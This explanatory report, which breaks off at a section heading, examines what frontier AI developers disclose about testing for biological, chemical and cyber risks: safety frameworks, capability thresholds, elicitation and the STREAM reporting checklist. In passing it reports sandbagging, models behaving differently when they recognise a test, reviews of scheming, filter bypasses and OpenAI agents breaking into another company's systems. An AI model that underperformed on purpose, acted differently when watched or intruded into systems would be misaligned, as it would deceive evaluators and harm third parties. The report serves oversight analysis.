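# What frontier AI developers publish, and withhold, about testing for extreme risks

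## The documents developers publish and the tests they describe

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and the companies that build them test many of them for abilities that could contribute to mass harm. Most of the attention goes to two dangers, help with biological or chemical weapons and help with large cyberattacks. Since September 2023 developers have published policies for handling these dangers, and they report test results for particular models. Most people outside the companies have no other evidence about the testing.

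Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) leaves out details a reader would need to assess the outside testing it describes. For chemical and biological risks, outside evaluators red-teamed the model, making open-ended attempts to draw harmful help from it. They found that it might save time for technically trained users and gave minimal, sometimes negative, help to people with less training. Google DeepMind judged the model acceptable to deploy. The report does not name the "third party evaluator(s)" or make clear whether there was more than one. It also does not describe the scenarios they tried or give the hours they spent.

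Outsiders also cannot work out what result would have changed the verdict. Google DeepMind uses an "alert threshold", a warning level set below the level of real concern. It stated that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but did not say where that threshold lay. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold under the previous version of the company's policy. Google DeepMind then revised the policy, describing the new version as better calibrated to real-world harm, and Gemini 3 Pro fell below the threshold. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that change came from the model and how much from the revision.

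The report describes Google's own red-teaming in useful detail. Experts designed detailed attack scenarios and split each into stages. Each stage had a short summary of what a person could learn from the internet alone, and the experts tried to get more than that out of the model. The report gives little detail about the external testing, which is the part that should reassure a skeptic. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter thezvi, said it was disappointing that the public knows so little about this testing. He argued that if Google named its testers, they could confirm the basic facts themselves.

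### Four kinds of document

| Document | Who writes it | When it appears | What it should establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | A standing policy, revised from time to time | Which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, and what it will do if it finds them |
| Model report (also "system card" or "model card") | The developer | Around a model's release | What the tests of that model found |
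| Risk report | The developer | Periodically, covering several models | How much risk the developer's models pose overall |
| Independent evaluator's report | An outside body | Whenever the evaluator has had access and publishes | Whether an outsider's tests, or an outsider's reading of the evidence, support the developer's claim |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a published safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, proposed such frameworks in 2023. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them, and California law now requires large developers to do so. The frameworks change often. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*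 (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework in August 2026, after its agents had broken into another AI company's systems. A statement that a model is "below the threshold" therefore refers to the threshold in a particular version of one company's policy.

Model reports apply the framework to a particular product. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for instance, presents its CBRN and cybersecurity tests as assessments under the company's own framework. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes its purpose more loosely, as providing "essential information", including known limitations and safety performance. Readers would expect the report on the day of release but do not always get it. Fortune (2025) found that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson called the card "forthcoming" on April 2, but Google had still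 not published it a week later.

Testing begins well before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to the public. So the tests in a model report may have been run on a version that nobody outside the company used. Google DeepMind, for example, ran its full set of CBRN tests on "a similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro and only limited additional tests on the final version.

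Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to AINews. Its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, is written as an argument. It uses eight numbered claims to reach an overall assessment of the risk from misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer never intended. The first claim is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the seventh is that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. A critic can dispute whichever claim looks weakest, which is hard to do with a page of test scores.

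A risk report covers a period, so it can also describe failures unrelated to a launch. *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores*, a news article from San Juan 8, describes one that Anthropic disclosed. Between May 2025 and April 2026, some traffic from outside contractors who collect human ratings of the models bypassed the filters for dangerous biological content. This traffic involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic re-examined the material, found 1,197 potentially worrying conversations, and reported no clearly concerning use that had given anyone a significant advantage toward a weapon. It still raised its estimate of the risk, because it had been relying on filters that were not applied to this traffic.

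The developer writes all of these documents, whereas an independent evaluator's report is in the evaluator's own words. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that a model is unable to scheme, meaning to work secretly against the people who oversee it. The evaluators of Gemini 3 Pro may have written an equally thorough report, but the public has only Google DeepMind's summary of it.

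### Thresholds, safeguards and elicitation

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a safety framework calls for stronger protections. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets one for CBRN weapons. A model reaches it by giving "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Uplift here means the help people gain from the model compared with a world without generative AI. The company developed the reference scenarios, which are routes to an attack, using published literature, case studies and expert judgment.

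OpenAI uses two levels for each danger, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical already needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, explains the Critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without step-by-step human direction. GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at this level.

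Developers sometimes treat a model as having crossed a threshold without having shown that it has. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology if it can give novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a browser and run code, it treated the product as High but said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the product could give such help. OpenAI applied the label as a precaution to activate the safeguards, so the label is weak evidence of what the product could do.

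Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as refusals trained into the model, filters on its inputs and outputs, and the suspension of suspicious accounts. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model can be judged "acceptable" if it reaches no threshold, which means it should lack the ability to contribute much to a severe attack, or if it reaches one but the company judges that safeguards have reduced the risk enough. To believe the verdict, a reader needs to know how hard testers tried to bring out the ability in the first case, and how hard someone tried to break the safeguards in the second.

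Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, extra training and computing power to get a model's best performance in a test. A model answering one question at a time without tools may do much worse than the same model with a code interpreter and many attempts. A model that refuses to answer scores zero even if it knows the answer. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists it as good practice to check whether low scores come from refusals or from "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms. Many developers get around refusals by testing a helpful-only model, a version without the trained refusals.

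Some published definitions do not separate what a model is able to do from what it refuses to do. Microsoft's framework, as METR quotes it, rates a model "Low" for CBRN weapons if it does not respond to questions about such attacks or responds only with public information. Read literally, this definition would give the lowest rating to a model that has expert knowledge but reliably refuses to share it, until someone bypassed the refusals.

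### Four kinds of test

The cheapest test to run is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, asks a model to work out what has gone wrong in a complicated virology experiment. Google DeepMind treats a low score on a benchmark as an indirect sign that the model could not help an attacker much, and a high score as a sign that it has knowledge necessary but not sufficient for an attack. Benchmarks are therefore most useful while models still do badly on them, and in biology models mostly no longer do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that most publicly described multiple-choice benchmarks on biological risk had quickly saturated, meaning that models approach the maximum score and their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI described the virology test as an exception,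 but Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* has reported that Claude, the company's model, went within a year from trailing world-class experts on it to comfortably beating them.

In red-teaming, people or programs probe the model without a fixed set of questions and follow up on whatever looks promising. The term covers both testing for dangerous abilities, as the evaluators of Gemini 3 Pro did, and testing safeguards. Anthropic, for example, offers rewards to outsiders who find ways past its filters for biological weapons. In October 2026, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* listed as complete the company's goal of building an internal method that finds at least as much as all those outsiders combined. OpenAI asks its biology red-teamers to get through every layer of defense in sequence, as a determined and well-resourced adversary would. A sentence such as "experts red-teamed the model for biological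 misuse" could describe any of this work. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is harder to interpret because the result depends on who was trying, with what access and for how long.

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people do a task. Researchers give some participants a model and others only the usual resources, then compare how they do on the same task. Panoplia Laboratories ran one in which novices attempted physical laboratory work relevant to a biological threat, some with language models and some with the internet alone. A randomized trial like this comes closest to showing that the model itself makes a difference, including in hands-on skills that a written test cannot measure. But it is slow, and models change in the meantime. Google DeepMind cited preliminary results from the Panoplia trial in its report on Gemini 3 Pro, but the participants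 had used models that included the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the company gave no figures.

Developers can test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks by giving it agentic tasks, in which it works by itself through a series of steps with tools, inside a simulated environment that keeps it away from real targets. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, developed with Carnegie Mellon University, according to a comparison of model reports by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Tests like this can show whether a model combines separate skills into a complete operation, but the results apply to real networks only to the extent that the simulation resembles them. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In its "key skills" test, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges from an older set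 but completed none of 13 from a newer set from start to finish. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level.

Developers then have to use such results to argue whether a model is safe, and the Frontier Model Forum describes several ways to do this. The simplest is to compare the model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently below one that the developer already considers safe, it needs little further testing. This argument does not work for a model that outscores all its predecessors. For such a model, the developer can look for a bottleneck, a requirement such as laboratory skill that experts think would stop most attackers, and test whether the model removes it. If no bottleneck remains, the developer can simulate a large part of the attack and measure how much the model helps. Each argument depends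 on a judgment that cannot be made from the scores alone, such as whether the older model was safe or whether the experts chose the right bottleneck.

### Whether a test was run, reported and any good

How well a developer reports a test is separate from how good the test is. The Future of Life Institute's comparison, which covers reports on eight companies' models from 2025, found no mention of cybersecurity tests for DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The companies may have run none, or they may have run some without reporting them. Meta stated that it had conducted expert-designed evaluations of whether Llama 4 could help people attack with chemical or biological weapons, but it disclosed neither their scope nor their method, so even a reader who trusts Meta cannot judge their quality.

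A report gives enough detail if a competent outsider can tell what the result supports. It needs to state which version of the model the testers used, how they elicited its abilities, what they compared it with and what score would have caused concern. STREAM, a 28-item standard from 2025 for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results, covers only whether reports give this kind of detail, not how good the tests are. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies STREAM to three reports.

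A well-reported test can still provide weak evidence. For its multiple-choice biology tests on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind explained that it had shuffled the answer options, asked each question several times and reported the overall share of correct answers. Yet the company calls such tests "high-level signals" of knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for harm. The red-teaming by outside experts was in principle a much more direct test of the danger. It may have been excellent, but readers can't tell from the published account how thorough it was or how long the evaluators spent on it.

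## How exact the published safety policies are

A developer's claim that a model is below a capability threshold can be no clearer than the threshold, and outsiders can hold a company to its testing policy only if they know what would violate it. In this section, a commitment is exact if an outsider could say what observation would show that the company had broken it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months, which is exact because a seven-month gap would break it. The policy also promises "significant effort" to investigate the case that the company's models are dangerous, which is inexact because nobody can say how much effort would be enough.

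An exact promise can still be hard for outsiders to check. If a company promises to test its models every three months, a late test breaks the promise, but employees may be the only people who know the date. An exact promise can also be too weak to be useful. For example, a company could promise to ask each new model one chemistry question, but it would learn almost nothing from the answer.

### Thresholds and what follows from them

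To reach the High level in biology under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model must give novices "meaningful" help beyond what they could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because if OpenAI compared each model with the previous year's chatbots, every model might look like a small step, however much help they gave in total. But the verdict still depends on the word "meaningful". If an uplift trial found that novices with the model completed 15 percent more of the work than novices without it, two honest readers could disagree about whether the model had reached High.

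For its automated tests, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. The section on these tests gives no figures, and the company's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, also weighs the rest of the evidence using "holistic judgment". Outsiders therefore cannot name a score that would oblige OpenAI to call a model High.

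Google DeepMind's threshold for CBRN weapons has the same weakness, since it puts no number on "low to medium resourced" or "severe scale". OpenAI, by contrast, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic's safety policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, so a finding about a model's hacking ability would not by itself put the model over a threshold.

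The threshold for automated research contains the most arithmetic. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Anthropic would also consider it crossed if AI progress doubled in speed and AI's own contribution to research was a plausible cause of much of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. The threshold still depends on Anthropic's judgment, because Anthropic does not name the measure of overall capability it would use and it decides what counts as plausible.

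A policy also needs to specify what happens when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's safeguards for a model rated High must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on the AI Lab Watch blog, called the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but objected that OpenAI did not state how confident it had to be in the safeguards. Without that, the review argued, the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Google DeepMind's standard of "acceptable" remaining risk is similarly imprecise.

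OpenAI's bluntest language is for the Critical level. Until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, it is to "halt further development". That clause became relevant in September 2026, when OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity. The word "halt" is clear, but the condition is loose, because OpenAI has to have specified the safeguards and decides for itself whether the specification is good enough. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Two weeks before the Astra decision it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Because OpenAI had stated only an expectation, the delay did not violate a commitment.

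### Testing and publication

Anthropic used to make more exact promises about testing, and it broke some of them. Its first policy, from 2023, called for tests every three months. The company's log of policy changes (Anthropic 2026) includes an October 2024 disclosure that it had finished the latest round three days late. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy.

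Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It said the three extra days had allowed better elicitation, which is a reasonable excuse, and readers could weigh it because the deadline was exact. The company concluded that it needed to track compliance better and that its policy needed more flexibility. It lengthened the testing interval to six months and replaced a rule about using 1 percent of computing power on elicitation with a promise to match the effort it expected from potential attackers. The current policy sets a schedule for risk reports, which must include test results for the models they cover, but no separate schedule for the tests.

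OpenAI promises that before deployment it will test "every frontier model" it plans to offer outside the company, so an untested release would clearly break the promise. Smaller updates are harder to judge, because the framework's coverage depends on whether they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", which OpenAI could hardly know without some testing. The Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases.

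OpenAI is nearly exact about elicitation. It promises to use its strongest settings, a version of the model with a "negligible rate" of safety refusals, and the "best presently-available scaffolds", meaning software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in steps. An outsider with enough detail about a test could show that OpenAI had used a poor scaffold or a model that kept refusing. OpenAI adds that even a good result from one round of elicitation is a lower bound on what the model can do.

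The promises about outside testing are much weaker. OpenAI promises to work with independent evaluators if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Anthropic promises to include outside tests "as appropriate", and requires outside review of its risk reports only in some circumstances. It is hard to think of evidence that would show either company had broken its promise about testing.

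A company may do more than its safety policy requires. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, is to examine selected models, including unreleased ones, for signs that they could work secretly against their developers. OpenAI's framework did not require these agreements, which the company said supported its commitments under a White House accord.

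For "major deployments", OpenAI says it will publish the scope of its tests, the results in each category and its reasons for going ahead, but it sets no deadline and may redact or summarize the material. Anthropic does set deadlines. Besides its regular risk reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any it has analyzed publicly.

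### How graders score the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, who worked at the AI risk group SaferAI, adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company, they published a score on every criterion, along with their reasoning, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement.

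Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score only 54 percent.

| Area | What the criteria cover | Median score | Score from copying the best peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown dangers and working out how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
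| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting the maximum acceptable risk and measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Choosing safeguards and checking that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Deciding who makes decisions and who checks them | 20% | 75% |

Most of the twelve companies scored near zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks. All scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Their plans for a model escaping human control were also thin and tended to describe research they hoped to do. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail anything like a senior officer responsible for risk.

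These percentages depend on the chosen criteria and their weights. The criteria follow a scheme whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also an author of the study. Frontier AI is much younger than aviation, so a low score is unsurprising. The comparison with peers is more informative because it uses commitments that at least one AI company has already published.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies more broadly. No company got more than a C+ in the July 2026 edition, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments, a practice they called "moving the goalposts". Because the Index covers many company practices besides the safety framework, its overall grades don't directly measure how exact a framework's wording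 is.

Developers can reply that such grades miss work they have not published, which is a fair objection when someone reads the grades as a measure of safety. Stelling and colleagues list as limitations that documented commitments may not reflect practice, and that they scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were. A company might test its models thoroughly despite a low score, or ignore the policy that earned it a high one. But outsiders cannot hold a company to work it has not published. They can use the grades to see whether a framework lacks a commitment that another includes, or whether a company has dropped one since the last version.

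Companies now have more than one framework, so a risk dropped from one may be covered in another. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework (Fortune, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025), saying that the risk did not meet its criteria for severe harm. A year later it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements and includes risk tiers for "harmful manipulation". Someone who graded only the Preparedness Framework would miss these tiers.

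### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, is the clearest case of a company loosening an exact commitment. The first version, from 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards needed at each. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, recounts that this version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. People could argue about what "adequate" meant, but they knew Anthropic would breach the policy if it continued past a level without the safeguards it had listed.

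The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. If a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation, but it says of the recommendations in general that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

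Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the automated-research threshold. In the first, it has or is about to have such a model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument, and it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Both promises depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals' unpublished work, and the company concedes that it will often know too little to tell whether they apply. In April 2026 it clarified that it may also pause in other circumstances, but it did not commit to doing so.

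Anthropic justified the change by arguing that one company cannot keep the overall risk low by itself. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. This argument supports a conditional promise, but the 2023 promise had no condition about rivals, although Anthropic could have included one. OpenAI's framework includes such a condition. It lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, but the company must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

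Anthropic rewrote its policy two weeks after saying that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old policy's threshold for automated research, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required the company to set out the main risks from misalignment and explain how it had dealt with them. Although the timing invites suspicion, Anthropic does not seem to have changed the policy just to avoid writing such a report, since it published one on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

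The rewrite made the policy less exact about when Anthropic would stop, but more exact about what it must disclose if it continues. Risk reports became a requirement, and Anthropic must use them to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risk. It must also report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described in the previous report. Since July 2026 it has had to disclose each redaction in the public version of a risk report. Another new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets out goals for improving the safeguards. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments" and promises to grade its progress on them publicly.

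### The dispute over vague thresholds

Anthropic defends the looser wording on scientific grounds, saying it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. When it moved away from fixed tests in 2024, it argued that they might miss new dangers or trigger protections too early, and that its most accurate tests changed often. Developers may also fear legal liability for missing an exact target, but the scientific argument would matter even without that fear. A company that promised in 2023 to rely on a particular multiple-choice biology test might now be bound to a test on which most models score close to the maximum.

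Critics answer that a company can state a threshold now and revise it openly if it proves wrong. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit limit on acceptable risk lets readers see when a company weakens its standards. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision is a sensible correction or a weakening of standards.

Anthropic's automated-research threshold provides evidence for both sides. The company clarified it in April 2026 and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The earlier wording had left unclear whether the threshold would be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed level. The July revision said it would not. So the developers are right that a numerical threshold can go wrong within months. But Anthropic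 fixed it by publishing the new wording with an explanation, as the critics recommend, and the revisions do not seem to have harmed the company.

The scientific argument explains only some of the vagueness. It applies best to risk analysis, where a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would still score only 39 percent. It is a poor excuse in governance, where such a company would score 75 percent but the median company scores 20. A company can name the person who can stop a release, or set a date for publishing its test results, without better science.

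Readers can assess a revised threshold only if the developer publishes both the old threshold and the new one. Google DeepMind did not disclose its revised alert threshold in its Gemini 3 Pro report, so readers could not check whether the company had corrected a mistake or lowered its standards.

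## How much detail the test reports give

Even when a developer publishes a threshold, readers need to know how it got the score it compares with that threshold. Two tests with the same name can differ in their questions, answer format and the tools available to the model. Any of these differences can change a score by more than the gap between one model and its successor.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. Three lead authors wrote separate drafts, merged them, and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Developers can use the checklist to write a model report, and outsiders can use it to grade one.

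### The checklist

| Category | Number of criteria | What readers should be able to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which attacker and which ability the test concerns, what scores would show that the ability is present or absent, and what a typical question and answer look like |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there are, what form the answers take, who wrote the answer key, and who or what graded the answers |
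| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were active, and how the testers drew out its best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | The scores, their margin of error, and the results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the test, or why there is no such comparison and what replaces it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, what it expects in the next few months, how long staff had to consider the results, and whether they disagreed |

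No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. Three apply if people graded the answers, and a different three apply if a model did. Three apply if the developer compared the tested model with human experts, and two apply if it did not. Counting each set of alternatives once leaves 23. The criteria on interpretation apply once to the whole set of tests.

Many of the criteria address a specific way that test results can mislead readers. For example, automated graders can favor answers from their own family of models, so the developer should name the grading model and say whether anyone checked its grades against human experts' grades. The strength of a claim that a model "beats experts" depends on who the experts were, how long they had and whether they had a reason to try hard. If they were rushed or bored, the model will look more dangerous than it is.

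Each criterion has a minimum requirement and some further details. A report gets 1 point if it contains the whole minimum and most of the further details, 0.5 if it contains only the minimum, and 0 if any of the minimum is missing. For the criterion on uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or a similar measure beside each score, and full credit also requires the number of times the testers ran the benchmark. A report that gives only the number of runs gets 0, so a developer can score zero on a criterion despite disclosing something useful. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it gets full marks on every criterion.

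STREAM counts information only if it is in the model report itself. For example, a developer gets no credit for expert scores published in a benchmark's own paper unless it repeats them in its report. The rule is meant to give readers all the evidence in one place, so that they don't miss anything important. It is also harsh, because a developer that refers readers to a full description elsewhere gets the same zero as one that has never published a description. STREAM is more lenient about hazardous details. A developer can withhold them without losing the point if it confirms that it showed them to an independent party and that party attests to what it saw.

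STREAM does not cover red-teaming or uplift trials, whose reports need other details, such as how participants were chosen. It covers which safeguards were active during a test but not whether they would stop an attacker. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards would do so.

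STREAM also does not grade the quality of the test, so a developer can get full marks for a poor test by describing it well enough for readers to see its flaws. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam's developers asked each biology knowledge question in a single turn, without tools or worked examples. Readers can tell from this that elicitation was light and that the model might do better with more help. Other flaws are harder to spot from a description. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that models increasingly recognize some tasks as tests and behave differently on them than in ordinary use. A developer could meet every STREAM criterion and still publish scores distorted in this way.

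### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applies the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three researchers who wrote it had all helped to write STREAM. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed at the time, so the results probably overstate how much detail the industry as a whole reports. The companies published the reports before STREAM existed, so they could not have written them to fit it.

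For most tests, two researchers separately graded every criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, usually by consensus and occasionally by majority vote. Only one researcher did the first grading of the Gemini report, for lack of time, but all three discussed it afterwards. They sent the grades to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalizing them. They still wrote that the grading "unavoidably required some subjective judgement" and that reasonable people could disagree with some of it.

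Together, the reports fully met eight of the 23 criteria, only partly met another eight, and did not meet the other seven at all. These totals use the best result that any company achieved on each criterion, for any test, and the reporting on individual tests met far fewer. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological threats. For their best-reported tests, Anthropic at least partly met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19.

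The companies left out different details, even when reporting on the same test. All three used a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its result but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human scores but no confidence intervals.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and gave no human scores, so readers could tell that the model had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When the researchers added published expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison on the virology test was uneven because the experts had answered in a harder format than the model.

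The Future of Life Institute's comparison of model reports, however, lists human and expert baselines among the details in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report. The two sets of reviewers may have counted different things, since the institute's list also covers open-ended questions judged by experts. Checking each test can reveal gaps that a broad list of topics misses.

### What none of the three reports contained

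The researchers singled out three of the seven unmet criteria. One asks for an example question with an answer. Developers may worry that an example will help an attacker, or that it will end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. But one question would do little to contaminate a whole benchmark, and under STREAM a developer may black out the name of a pathogen and most of the method. OpenAI published a redacted example of this kind in 2024. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, also recommends including one example question, with any hazardous information redacted, in its *Issue Brief* on reporting biological safety tests.

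The reports also lacked a full account of elicitation. To get even half a point, a developer must describe how it prompted the model, how it sampled the answers, and any tools or scaffold it used. Many reports cover some of this. Full credit requires much more, including limits on time or output, settings such as temperature (which controls how random the answers are) and, if possible, the prompts themselves. The researchers accept that some of these details may be commercially valuable or useful to attackers.

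The third gap concerns falsification, meaning which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic's Opus 4 report gave a threshold for each benchmark, but did not specify how many tests the model would have to fail, or in what combination, to change the overall verdict. OpenAI had "indicative thresholds" but did not publish the figures. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a better answer. Before testing, the developer lists five conditions, such as scoring above the expert average on two benchmarks or raising novices' performance by 30 percentage points, and commits to a higher risk rating if the model meets any three.

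Developers can object that such a rule is too rigid for a young science, as they do with exact capability thresholds. The researchers suggest that a developer publish an indicative set of results in advance and still be able to revise it.

### One virology test in several formats

In its report on o3, OpenAI gave the model a score of 59 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as its predecessor o1. A reader could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving problems in a virology laboratory.

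OpenAI had asked the model to pick a single correct answer to each question. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must identify every correct answer and gets no credit for an incomplete set. On a question with five options, a guesser has five possible answers to choose from in OpenAI's format and 31 in SecureBio's. When SecureBio tested o3 and o1 in the harder format, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent.

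| Format | o1 | o3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one correct answer | 59% | 59% | 0 points |
| Identify all correct answers | 35% | 44% | 9 points |

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that the easier format may have been saturated. That seems likely, though the questions also changed slightly, because OpenAI had used an early version of the test. OpenAI could hardly have warned readers that it was departing from the recommended format, since SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report. The company did state which format it had used, which allowed others to find the problem. It did even better with its test on laboratory protocols, clearly explaining that it had replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones.

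In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the virology test. The fairer comparison is almost certainly with o3's 44 percent, because Anthropic had used the harder format for Opus 4 and reported no change in how it ran the test for Opus 5 beyond keeping its tools compatible. But o3 had also scored 0.59 on the easier format 15 months earlier, which could mislead anyone comparing companies. Human experts average 22.1 percent. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI tested Grok 4 on a text-only version, which leaves out the images that many of the problems depend on.

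Smaller choices in scoring can also change the results. Beam's developers noticed that some models copied a dollar sign into their answers on the biology tests, which made the scoring program treat clear answers as missing. They removed the sign before scoring and disclosed that they had done so. If they had not noticed the problem, those models would have looked less knowledgeable, and therefore safer, than they were.

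### What 33 questions can show

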